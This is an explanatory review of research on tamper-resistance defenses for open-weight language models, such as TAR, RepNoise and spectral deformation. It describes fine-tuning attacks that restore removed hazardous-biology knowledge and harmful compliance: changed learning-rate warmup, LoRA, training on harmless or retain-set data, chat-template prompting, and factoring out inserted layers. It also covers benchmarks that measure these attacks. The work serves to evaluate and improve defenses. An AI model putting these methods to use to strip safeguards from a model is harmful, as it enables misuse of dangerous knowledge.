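One of the TAR team's attacks began with 30 steps of warmup and then kept the learning rate constant. Qi and colleagues extended the warmup to 100 steps and gradually lowered the learning rate afterwards. They kept the same data, optimizer, peak learning rate, batch size and total of 1,000 steps. In the TAR team's own code, the original attack gave very different results from run to run and sometimes failed, while the new one consistently recovered most of the model's biology score. The new attack worked even better with the Hugging Face trainer.

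This was an adaptive attack in Athalye and colleagues' sense. The testers looked at why some of the original runs failed, found that training became unstable in the first few steps, and chose a schedule to prevent this. But they changed the warmup and the decay together, so the experiment doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough, which a developer trying to repair the defense would want to know.

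The comparison between full-parameter training and LoRA changes only the training method. Qi and colleagues confirmed the TAR team's finding that LoRA largely broke the defense.

It is still surprising that LoRA was the stronger attack, because full-parameter training adjusts far more numbers. A likely reason is that the attacks TAR simulated during its training, as Tamirisa and colleagues list them, were all full-parameter ones and did not include LoRA. The size of the steps may also matter more than the method, because the same learning rate has different effects on LoRA's small added matrices and on the original weights. Either way, a test that includes only the seemingly most powerful method can miss one that needs less compute and works better.

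### Training on data that should not help

The attacks so far used text that an attacker would naturally choose, such as hazardous biology or harmful answers. Qi and colleagues also tried text that should have been useless to an attacker if the defenses had removed information.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on the "retain set", the text the TAR team chose to represent what the model was supposed to keep. With the longer warmup and gradual decay, 1,000 steps on this text alone recovered most of the biology score in both the original and the new code. They conclude that the hazardous knowledge had probably stayed in the model, since the retain set shouldn't contain it.

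But the retain set may contain text that helps with the test questions. Tamirisa and colleagues selected passages relevant to biology from a large public collection of text and had a language model label each one as "Cellular Biology" or not. The 7,558 passages with that label became the text to forget, and the other 42,426 became the retain set. The retain set is therefore mostly text from neighboring fields, and the model must have mislabeled some passages. Passages about viruses or immunology could easily have ended up in the retain set, so the attack could have retaught part of what TAR had removed.

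Reteaching is unlikely to explain most of the recovery. The attack made about one and a half passes through the retain set, a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of words from which Llama 3 learned biology. With some settings and seeds, training the biology-defended model on biology text also restored its scores on chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology passages can't teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. But the biology safeguard was never meant to remove it, so this result shows only that training can undo TAR's effects without supplying the missing content, not that the same happened with the hazardous biology.

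A result from Tamirisa and colleagues suggests that not all training undoes TAR. They trained the defended model on economics texts for two epochs. Its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, their learning rate was a tenth of the one in the retain-set attack, and the schedule also differed, so the training may have been too weak to disturb the defense. Failure to recover knowledge is also weaker evidence than success, because the knowledge could be either gone or still present but suppressed.

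Two further experiments would help show whether reteaching explains TAR's recovery. One is to train on economics texts with the stronger settings. The other, a clean-model control, is to use the retain set to train a comparable model that never learned the hazardous biology. If that model's score stayed near 25%, reteaching could not explain the recovery. Neither team reports such a control.

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with two sets of 100 examples each, neither of which contained a harmful question or answer. One set gave the model a new identity as an obedient assistant and taught it to begin its answers by agreeing to help. The other came from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and was selected by comparing the model's internal representations. This selection method came from earlier work on harmless data that weakens safeguards. After 25 passes through either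 set, the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions, across five random seeds and three sets of test questions.

A hundred polite answers can't have taught the model about 14 categories of crime and abuse, so the reteaching objection is weak here. A better objection is that answering harmful questions may not require special information. A model that knows about crowds, pockets and distraction can work out how to pick a pocket, and RepNoise was designed to leave general knowledge intact. On that view, the harmless examples restored the habit of answering, and the model drew on general knowledge for the answers. That would still count against the defense, because removing "harmful information" would not be enough to prevent harmful answers.

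Rosati and colleagues had tried the same two kinds of attack, one using an obedient identity and the other using harmless data, and reported that RepNoise could mitigate them. The two teams' versions probably differed in strength. The RepNoise team used substitute data to recreate a 100-example harmful attack from the same earlier study, and the attack raised even the undefended model's harmfulness score only from 0.04 to 0.06. The team also found that a standard attack on the RepNoise model reached a score of 0.27 after harmless training on one data-to-text task, compared with 0.08 without that training. They wrote that harmless fine-tuning might undo the defense and that future work should investigate this.

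### Asking the questions differently

The strongest evidence that a defended model had kept its knowledge comes from the first version of TAR's biology model. This evidence involved no training, so the model could not have relearned the knowledge.

The standard way to run the WMDP test is to give the model a four-option question as plain text and check which of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability as the next token. Run this way, the model scored 24.0%, about what random guessing would score. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The model now replied in sentences that often didn't start with a letter, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o and human readers identify the option chosen in each reply. The score was above 45% with either kind of grader, even though replies without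 a recognizable choice counted as wrong.

This test changed several things at once: the template, the scoring and a special token that marks the start of a text. A second set of measurements, all scored by the most probable letter, separates some of them:

| Format of the question | Llama 3 | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Start token added | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
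| Chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding one token at the start raised the first version's score by almost 16 points. In the left column, the chat template lowers the score of ordinary Llama 3 by 15 points or more because the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a word than with a letter, not because it has lost any knowledge of biology. Scoring only the first letter therefore underestimates a model's knowledge when it answers in chat format.

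The TAR team found the cause. On October 14, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository, that one of the datasets meant to preserve the model's usefulness was contaminated with a lot of the biology that the model was supposed to forget. TAR had therefore been protecting that knowledge while also trying to suppress it. The dataset was made up of instructions and answers, which may be why a chat format brought the knowledge back. The team cleaned the data and trained a second version with the same method and settings. That version stays near 25% in every format (right column).

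The correction fixed this weakness but didn't make the defense durable. The corrected version broke in the tests with new seeds, the longer warmup, LoRA and the retain set.

### Side effects of the second version

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the second version had become too sensitive. They wrote 100 elementary biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. The answers had a perplexity of 3.8 for ordinary Llama 3, 5.0 for the first version and 16.4 for the second. Adding the start token raised the second version's perplexity to 91.6. The second version answered "What is microbiology?" with a string of code fragments and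 pieces of words in several languages.

The damage wasn't limited to biology, and in most other areas the first version had been even worse:

| Test | Llama 3 | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
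| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues ran every test on each model with and without the start token, and these are the better of the two scores.

The biology model lost only about ten points on the multiple-choice test in the top row, which the TAR team had used to measure its general ability. A model can pass such a test by preferring the right letter, even if it can't write a coherent sentence. The biology model did much worse on tasks that require several lines of working, and it could barely do arithmetic.

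The bottom two rows show a different kind of drawback. Although TAR was meant to make the model safer, the second version answered more than four times as many of HEx-PHI's harmful requests as ordinary Llama 3. Training against one danger seems to have weakened Llama 3's existing refusals. Tests of biology knowledge and general ability would not have revealed this.

Tamirisa and colleagues offer a way to reduce the damage. Developers can choose how much weight TAR's training gives to resistance relative to usefulness. When the researchers gave resistance a quarter of its usual weight, the general knowledge score rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, but the average biology score after attacks also rose, from 35.2% to 39.9%. They did not report this milder version's scores in mathematics or on elementary biology questions.

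### What the defenses may still be worth

Both teams had disclosed important weaknesses before anyone else tested their work. Tamirisa and colleagues had also written that attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistance, and that it should only supplement other measures. In the reruns, RepNoise and TAR also failed in conditions where the papers had reported success.

The reruns do not directly test TAR's revised claim, because Qi and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps and the TAR team's revised tests stop at 500. But the team's revised list of attacks does not include the longer warmup followed by gradual decay, and it is unknown whether that attack would succeed within 500 steps.

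Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses may still make attacks harder in some cases. One of the TAR team's tests provides some evidence for this. An attack on an older method called LLMU recovered the hidden knowledge in under 20 steps, while the same attack on TAR made no progress in 1,000. An attacker who tried only once, with ordinary settings, would often have failed against TAR.

The difference in cost is small. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of 10,000 fine-tuning steps in one study of a fairly small model at about $200, or two cents a step. At that rate, 20 steps cost 40 cents, a run of 1,000 steps $20, and five such runs $100. The better attacks don't cost more either. Qi and colleagues estimate that the longer warmup needed the same amount of computation as the original attack, and that LoRA needed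 about a fifth less.

Each step would take much more compute for the largest models, which have hundreds of times as many weights. But according to the essay, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed to break a safeguard changes with model size, so we can't tell from the TAR and RepNoise results how much compute an attack on the largest models would take.

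## Why small changes to training settings defeat a defense

A longer warmup made an unreliable attack on TAR dependable, without giving the attacker new data or extra computing power. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and gradient size during three attacks on the second version of TAR.

### The loss spike

Two of the three attacks used the TAR team's own settings. In both, the gradients were extremely large at the start, and the loss on the attacker's biology text spiked within the first few steps. With the longer warmup, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

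Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which break the model before it has learned anything. If so, some attacks failed because they broke the model, even though its weights may still have held the knowledge. Smaller early training steps avoid this damage and let the attack recover the knowledge.

One of the failing attacks had a 30-step warmup, but that seems to have been too short. After ten steps, a 30-step warmup has reached a third of the full learning rate, while a 100-step warmup has reached only a tenth. The new attack also lowered the learning rate after the warmup ended, which was too late to prevent the spike but may have helped the attack in other ways.

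The spike also suggests that the first few steps may have broken the model in the TAR team's attack where the loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps. A low final loss and a biology score near chance would be much better evidence of resistance, because they would show that the training had worked but hadn't restored the knowledge.

### What would confirm the suspicion

The paper's main text says "we suspect", while an appendix calls the exploding gradients "the key reason" that TAR works. The evidence supports the more cautious wording, because the charts show only that the spike and the failures occur together. A longer warmup could have helped for some other reason.

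The explanation also has a gap, because all these attacks used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A gradient a thousand times larger doesn't produce a step a thousand times larger. In AdamW's first step, nearly every weight moves by about the learning rate, however large its gradient is. The large gradients more likely mean the loss is so steep at that point that even steps of ordinary size overshoot.

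Several experiments could settle the matter, but Qi and colleagues report none of them. The same attack sometimes worked and sometimes failed depending on the seed, so testers could check whether the runs with the biggest spikes ended with the lowest scores. They could test general ability just after the spike, to see whether the model was already broken. They could run the same attacks on ordinary Llama 3, to see whether TAR causes the spike at all. Most directly, they could rerun an attack that usually fails and limit how far the weights can move in the first few steps, changing nothing else. If that attack then recovered the knowledge, the early steps must have been the problem.

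### A model with one weight

A very simple example shows how a learning rate that works on one model can fail on another. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and that the attacker's loss is ½λw². The number λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The loss is lowest at w = 0, which stands for the fully restored behavior. The gradient is λw, so with learning rate η one step of plain gradient descent gives

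new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step multiplies w by the same factor. With λ = 100 and a starting value of w = 1:

| Learning rate η | Factor | w after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −2 | −2, 4, −8 |
| 0.015 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 |

Training converges only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a learning rate below 2/λ, or 0.02 here. At a learning rate of 0.03, ten steps take w from 1 to 1,024 and the loss from 50 to over 52 million. At 0.01, a single step reaches the minimum.

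Now suppose that λ was 10 in the original model and that a defense raised it to 100. A learning rate of 0.03 works on the original model, where the factor is 0.7. A tester who reused that rate on the defended model would see the attack diverge and might conclude that the defense works. (The RepNoise team picked its learning rates on the undefended model.) But the restored behavior is still at w = 0, and a learning rate of 0.01 reaches it in one step.

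The example leaves out two things that matter for TAR. The first is that curvature changes as the weights move. If λ stayed at 100, warming up to a rate of 0.03 would only delay divergence until the rate passed 0.02. The successful attack on TAR reached the same peak learning rate as the unsuccessful ones. So if high curvature is the right explanation, the high-curvature region must lie near the starting weights, and the model must have left it by the time the learning rate peaked.

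The example also uses plain gradient descent. With only one weight, AdamW would take practically the same steps whatever λ was, so raising λ would achieve nothing. But in a model with eight billion weights, AdamW moves nearly all of them at once. If each moves by the same small amount, the combined step is about 90,000 times as long as any single weight's. Because AdamW rescales each weight separately, it can still overshoot in a steep direction that involves many weights together.

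### Obstructing an attack and removing its target

A defense that obstructs training may work only for certain settings, but if a defense removes knowledge, the model lacks it until someone supplies it again. New seeds and a longer warmup change the path training takes through the weights without supplying any knowledge of biology. Both changes defeated TAR, as one would expect if it mostly obstructed training.

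The adversarial-example defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke had the same weakness. Those defenses spoiled the gradients an attacker uses to choose which pixels to change, but images that fooled the classifier still existed, and attackers found them once they had a better way to estimate the gradients. The comparison is inexact because an attacker who fine-tunes a model follows gradients with respect to the weights, and every step changes the model that produces the next gradient. More can go wrong during a fine-tuning run, and the attacker has more settings to adjust.

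Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defense is only obstructing gradients. One is that attacks without access to the model's internals do better than attacks with full access, which should never happen if both work properly. LoRA succeeded against TAR where full-parameter training often failed, which looks like a similar sign.

Obstructing training also gives no protection against attacks that don't train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that such attacks brought back some of the harmful answers that TAR and a similar defense had blocked.

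### A theory of slow training

If TAR makes training difficult by accident, a developer might do better by making it difficult on purpose. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the limits of this approach in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. (Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.) In convergence-rate control, a developer changes a model once, before release, so that later training needs as many steps as possible to reach the attacker's goal. The threat model excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill one, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs.

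The theory replaces λ with a more general quantity, the smoothness constant L. It is the smallest number such that moving the weights by some distance never changes the gradient by more than L times that distance. For gradient descent with the learning rate 1/L, a standard result says that training will find a point where the gradient is no larger than ε within

(L × D)² / ε² steps

where D is the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient is zero. Nesterov's method, which has the best possible guarantee of any method that uses only gradients, needs about √(2LD²/ε) steps on a bowl-shaped loss, with ε now measuring how far the loss is from its minimum. Both numbers grow with L and with D.

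Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker down. A developer could look for weights from which training gets stuck at a high loss, but such weights are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and random noise in training can get a model unstuck. A developer could increase D, the distance to weights that do the new task well, but fine-tuning usually starts close to such weights, and methods for increasing that distance haven't worked. The remaining option is to change L.

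The formulas give a number of steps that is certain to be enough, but an attacker may need far fewer. The one-weight model with λ = 100 needed only one step. High curvature slows training when some directions are steep and others are flat. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1. The first weight's curvature keeps the learning rate below 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, the second weight shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. A developer can therefore make a few directions extremely steep to slow training in all the others.

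### Spectral deformation

Rosati and colleagues based their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), on this idea. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presents it as a lock that prevents training on any task.

SpecDef relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same thing. Multiplying a number by 0.5 gives the same result as multiplying it by b = 5,000 and then by c = 0.0001. Suppose the attacker wants the overall multiplier to be 1, so the loss is ½(cb − 1)². The curvature would be 1 with a single weight of 0.5, but with two weights it is b², or 25 million, in the direction of c, and plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.00000008. If the whole model is trained at a rate low enough to avoid this, the other weights hardly move, and rounding may erase their tiny changes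 completely.

In a real model, SpecDef does this to matrices. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef selects a few weight matrices, multiplies the largest singular values of each by a factor α, and inserts an extra layer that reverses the stretching. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. The paper proves that, for a suitable weight matrix W,

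largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(W) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W. A and C come from other parts of the network, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of theirs, and the cosines measure how well they line up with W. Making σ₁(W) large enough will push the curvature above any chosen level, unless one of the other factors is zero. In practice some of them can be very small, so developers have to find out by experiment which matrices to change and how large α must be.

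Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been trained with another method to forget hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, the model regained a score above 60% within about 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000 in five layers, training diverged at all five learning rates and with all three seeds, usually within about ten steps. Before the attack, scores on tests of general ability changed by no more than one percentage point, even with much larger values of α.

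The defense was counted as successful if an attack doubled the model's perplexity. That criterion is reasonable for a single run, but the attacker still has the original file and can try again with different settings. If a run visibly diverges within ten steps, the attacker learns that the settings were wrong while using very little compute.

The result still depends on those settings. Another experiment tested whether an image generator could be retrained to imitate Van Gogh after a different method had erased the style. The generator relearned the style at the two lowest of five learning rates when α was 10,000, but at none of them when α was a billion. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open-weight models.

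### Changing the optimizer or rewriting the weights

An optimizer that measured the curvature could take short steps in steep directions and long ones in flat directions. In the one-weight example, Newton's method divides the gradient by λ and reaches the minimum in one step, whatever λ is. Rosati and colleagues therefore attacked SpecDef with three optimizers designed to handle uneven curvature better: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon did best, but all of its runs diverged once α reached 100,000.

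SpecDef may resist optimizers that use curvature for two reasons. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate a separate curvature for each weight, but most of the curvature that SpecDef adds comes from interactions between weights. Even the exact version of Newton's method relies on the curvature staying roughly constant over a step, and SpecDef often makes it change faster. In one experiment, six optimizers, each with its settings tuned, were used to train a tiny network to separate two interlocking spirals of points. After SpecDef, Adam's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, and no other optimizer exceeded 65%. The exact Newton method had reached only about 62% before SpecDef, so its result is little evidence of whether SpecDef works against it.

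Rewriting the weights works much better than changing the optimizer. An attacker can simply multiply the inserted layer back into its neighbor, just as 5,000 × 0.0001 gives 0.5 again. The paper acknowledges that SpecDef is not secure for this reason. A cleverer defense might hide the extra layers, so the paper proves a result that doesn't depend on finding them. Suppose a network has n weight matrices, and the largest singular value in any of them is M. An attacker can reduce it to

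M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, without changing what the model computes. The proof splits each large stretch into k equal smaller ones. If M is a million, one extra layer per matrix reduces it to 1,000, two reduce it to 100, and five reduce it to 10. If the developer raises M to a billion, the attacker needs eight layers per matrix to get down to 10. The defense has become a thousand times stronger by its own measure, and the attacker has had to add only three more layers per matrix.

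Rosati and colleagues tried this attack on a model with 360 million parameters after applying SpecDef to all its layers with α at ten million. The attack enlarged the model to about 5 billion parameters, raised the average time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, and increased memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. A similar increase in memory use could be a serious obstacle for someone whose hardware can barely hold the original model, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

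Another theorem shows that a developer can raise the curvature of a standard network without limit only through its weight matrices. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the simple nonlinear functions between the matrices, along with their first two derivatives, don't amplify their inputs much. The paper concludes that convergence-rate control can't provide security against skilled attackers, although it may prevent people from removing safeguards by accident.

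At one point the paper says that the attack works against any method that tries to maximize harmful training time. The theorems cover only defenses that raise the curvature and leave the model's outputs essentially unchanged. A defense that really removed knowledge would change what the model can compute. It would increase D, the distance the attacker has to cover in the formula, and splitting matrices into smaller factors would not bring the knowledge back.

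### Do TAR and RepNoise work this way?

The measurements don't support the idea that TAR unintentionally works the same way as SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues compared the singular values of several defended models, including TAR and RepNoise, with those of the original Llama 3. The values were nearly the same, and none was above about 15. To check whether the defenses worked by making gradients noisy, they also averaged gradients over more examples, but this made little difference for most of the defenses.

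They think these defenses make the loss unusually flat in the directions an attacker needs, almost the opposite of high curvature, so ordinary steps achieve too little. To test this, they made the defended models slightly steeper by applying SpecDef with α = 10. RepNoise had not reached 60% on the biology questions after 510 steps, but the steeper version reached 60% in about 26. TAR went from 30% after 510 steps to an average of 51% after about 70, though at least one run diverged. However, the same change cut the steps undefended Llama 3 needed from 100 to 20, so some of the improvement has nothing to do with the defenses.

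Tests with different learning rates are also more consistent with a flat loss than a steep one. TAR resisted fine-tuning only at the lowest rate, where its score was still 31% after 510 steps. At the four higher rates, the score passed 60% within about 130 steps. The one-weight example shows the opposite pattern for a steep loss, which blocks training at high learning rates but not at low ones.

Other results from the same paper suggest that TAR is unstable as well. AdaHessian recovered the biology score of most defended models, but TAR was the only one of the six defenses that diverged in every AdaHessian run at all three learning rates. It was also the only defended model with a diverging run in the α = 10 test. A loss can be steep in some directions and flat in others, so both explanations may be partly right, with large early steps able to break a TAR model and small ones able to take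 a long time to make progress. Nobody has yet measured the loss curvature along the paths of a successful and a failed attack, which would show where the steep and flat regions are.

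## Tests across many models, attacks and training lengths

The reruns covered only two defenses, RepNoise and TAR. Researchers have proposed dozens of others, and their results are hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks, test questions and training lengths. A fair comparison requires running the same attacks on every defense and on undefended models.

### Searching for the strongest attack

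*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters each. Five were versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model that other teams had released with built-in defenses, including TAR.

Two of the attacks fine-tune on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. Six use harmful data and differ in the training method, the language or the wording of the prompts. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. For every pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. The search ran separately on each model, whereas the RepNoise team's tests relied on settings chosen for an undefended model.

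An automatic grader called StrongREJECT then scored each model's answers to harmful requests. It gives an answer between 0 and 1, depending on whether the answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. For each pair, Hossain and colleagues report the highest harmfulness score among the trials that satisfied

MMLU-Pro score after the attack ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro score before it

where MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This is a utility bound. A model that starts at 0.45 must still score at least 0.405 for the attack to count. Without the bound, the search can pick models that agree to everything but know very little. In one unlimited search on Qwen3-8B, the attack with the highest harmfulness score cut MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

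The bound depends on a single test of ability, MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues justify this by noting that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more, scores on four other tests also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. But the bound needs the converse, that other abilities hold up whenever MMLU-Pro scores do. TAR's biology model gives reason to doubt this, because it lost only about ten points on a similar multiple-choice test but nearly all its ability to do arithmetic.

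All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. An attack that combines harmful fine-tuning with wording meant to get past refusals gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only that attack would have underestimated the risk for the other seven.

Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests. After one kind of LoRA attack, Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion. Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion parameters and 0.81 at 8 billion.

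Small differences between models are harder to interpret, because the grader scores writing quality as well as compliance. After attacks, Llama 3 chat models usually scored higher than their base models. Refusal rates were similar, so the chat models seem to have scored higher mainly because they wrote better answers.

### What the defenses added

Four of the five released defenses made little difference to the worst score. CRL, one of the four, scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. After harmless fine-tuning, CRL averaged 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35, so CRL may prevent some accidental damage.

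TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About eight points of that 27-point drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

This damage makes it hard to credit the defense for the 0.12. A model that knows less will write less specific and less convincing answers, which lowers its harmfulness score even if it complies just as readily. The utility bound doesn't correct for this because it is set relative to the defended model's score, so an attack on TAR only had to leave it with about 0.16 on MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues also used a sample of 560 questions, on which a score of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.016, nearly as large as the 0.018 that TAR was allowed to lose. It would be better to compare TAR with an undefended model damaged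 to the same degree.

Released models test a defense only as its developers applied it, on the model they chose. Hossain and colleagues therefore rewrote seven defenses (Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, T-Vaccine and TAR) and applied each to two versions of Llama 3 and to Qwen3-8B:

| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model, on the Llama 3 chat model and Qwen3-8B |
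| TAR | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model, with no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on Llama 3, yet average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or above |

These defenses used the default settings from their original papers, which may not suit a different model. Poor tuning could therefore explain a defense's poor result, just as it can explain a failed attack. To check this, Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defenses, Booster and a second version of TAR. Several of the seven defenses were also designed against weaker attackers, so the team added a weak LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data.

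They first searched for the most effective version of the weak attack on the undefended model, and then for the defense settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the most effective versions of both the weak and full-strength attacks on the tuned defense, because otherwise each defense would have faced only the attack it had been tuned to stop.

Tuned Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. Tuned TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama 3 chat model. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. But after the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defense, tuned or not.

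So a defense that fails in the worst case can still be useful. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can limit the number of steps and screen the data, which restricts an attacker to something like the weak attack, while someone who has downloaded the weights can use the stronger one.

### Measuring the whole training run

TamperBench records how harmful a model is after an attack, but not when during training it became so. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They therefore test each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At step t they calculate

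safety(t) = 1 − accuracy on WMDP's biology questions

capability(t) = average accuracy on three general tests

and define the tamper resistance integral as the area under the product of the two:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

where T is the length of the attack. Taken literally, this formula could give a score of up to 500 for a 500-step attack. The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

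Suppose two models both start with a safety of 0.75 and end with 0.40, while their capability stays at 0.60. The product of safety and capability then falls from 0.45 to 0.24 for both, so a test at the end gives them the same score. If the first model fails before the check at step 100 and the second fails only after the check at step 400, their average products are about 0.26 and 0.43, respectively.

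Multiplying the two quantities also stops a useless model from getting a high score because it can't answer hazardous questions. TAR had an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144, and it came last of the eleven models, with a TRI of 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). A safety of 0.917 means that TAR answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. A model that merely lacked the knowledge could guess and get about 25%, so TAR was probably failing to give usable answers.

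The other scores are weaker evidence about defenses than they appear from the ranking. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model ranked first, at 0.358, but it wasn't one of the three models with a tamper defense. A version of Llama 3 with latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal representations during training to make it more robust, scored 0.321. The undefended comparison model, the slightly newer Llama 3.1, scored 0.316. But halving the batch size changed Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, over four times the gap between it and the LAT model. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test.

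They argue that the TRI reflects the models more than the choice of attack, because the ranking hardly changed across four sets of training data. But all four attacks used full-parameter training with the same learning rate. The ranking might well change with LoRA or a longer warmup, both of which made a large difference to TAR.

The TRI also averages over time, whereas an attacker can save copies of the model throughout training and use the best one. A worst-case measure would take the lowest safety at any step where capability was still acceptable. The individual curves are useful here because they show that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack, so a single test at the end could fall during a recovery and overstate the model's safety.

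### Steps, examples and what a short attack can show

TamperTest stops at 500 steps, as TAR's revised tests do, so both miss longer attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas in outside tests the best defenses lasted around several hundred steps.

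Hossain and colleagues restate this finding as a gap between thousands or tens of thousands of *steps* and several hundred. But one step usually processes many examples. At 64 examples per step, 500 steps use 32,000 examples, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same amount of training. TAR's change from "thousands" to "hundreds of steps" shows that some of the gap is real, but part of it may be a difference in units.

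A collection of earlier attacks in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gives the largest number of steps in each study, which ranged from 8 to 3,000. Some of the entries, with the team's own attack at the bottom, are:

| Study | Most examples per step | Most steps | Most different examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 64 | 16 | 128 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 128 | 500 | 54,258 |
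| Qi and colleagues | 64 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 16 | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each number is the maximum across a study's experiments, so a row may combine different runs. If Qi and colleagues' maxima came from one run, that run processed 64,000 examples, counting repeats. O'Brien and colleagues' attack had ten times as many steps but processed only 2.5 times as many examples. A report of resistance should therefore give the number of steps, the batch size and the length of the examples, or the total amount of text.

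In the top row's study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues deliberately kept their fine-tuning attacks very short, at no more than 16 steps. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 forget hazardous biology, saved eight copies at different stages of each treatment, and added TAR's released model, for a total of 65 models. They tested each model with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or internal representations.

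These are the results for four of the methods, using the copy of each that best combined forgetting with general ability:

| Method | Biology score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
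| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting and RepNoise would have looked very strong if they had been tested only with prompt attacks. A single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Such brief training is very unlikely to have taught the models that much biology.

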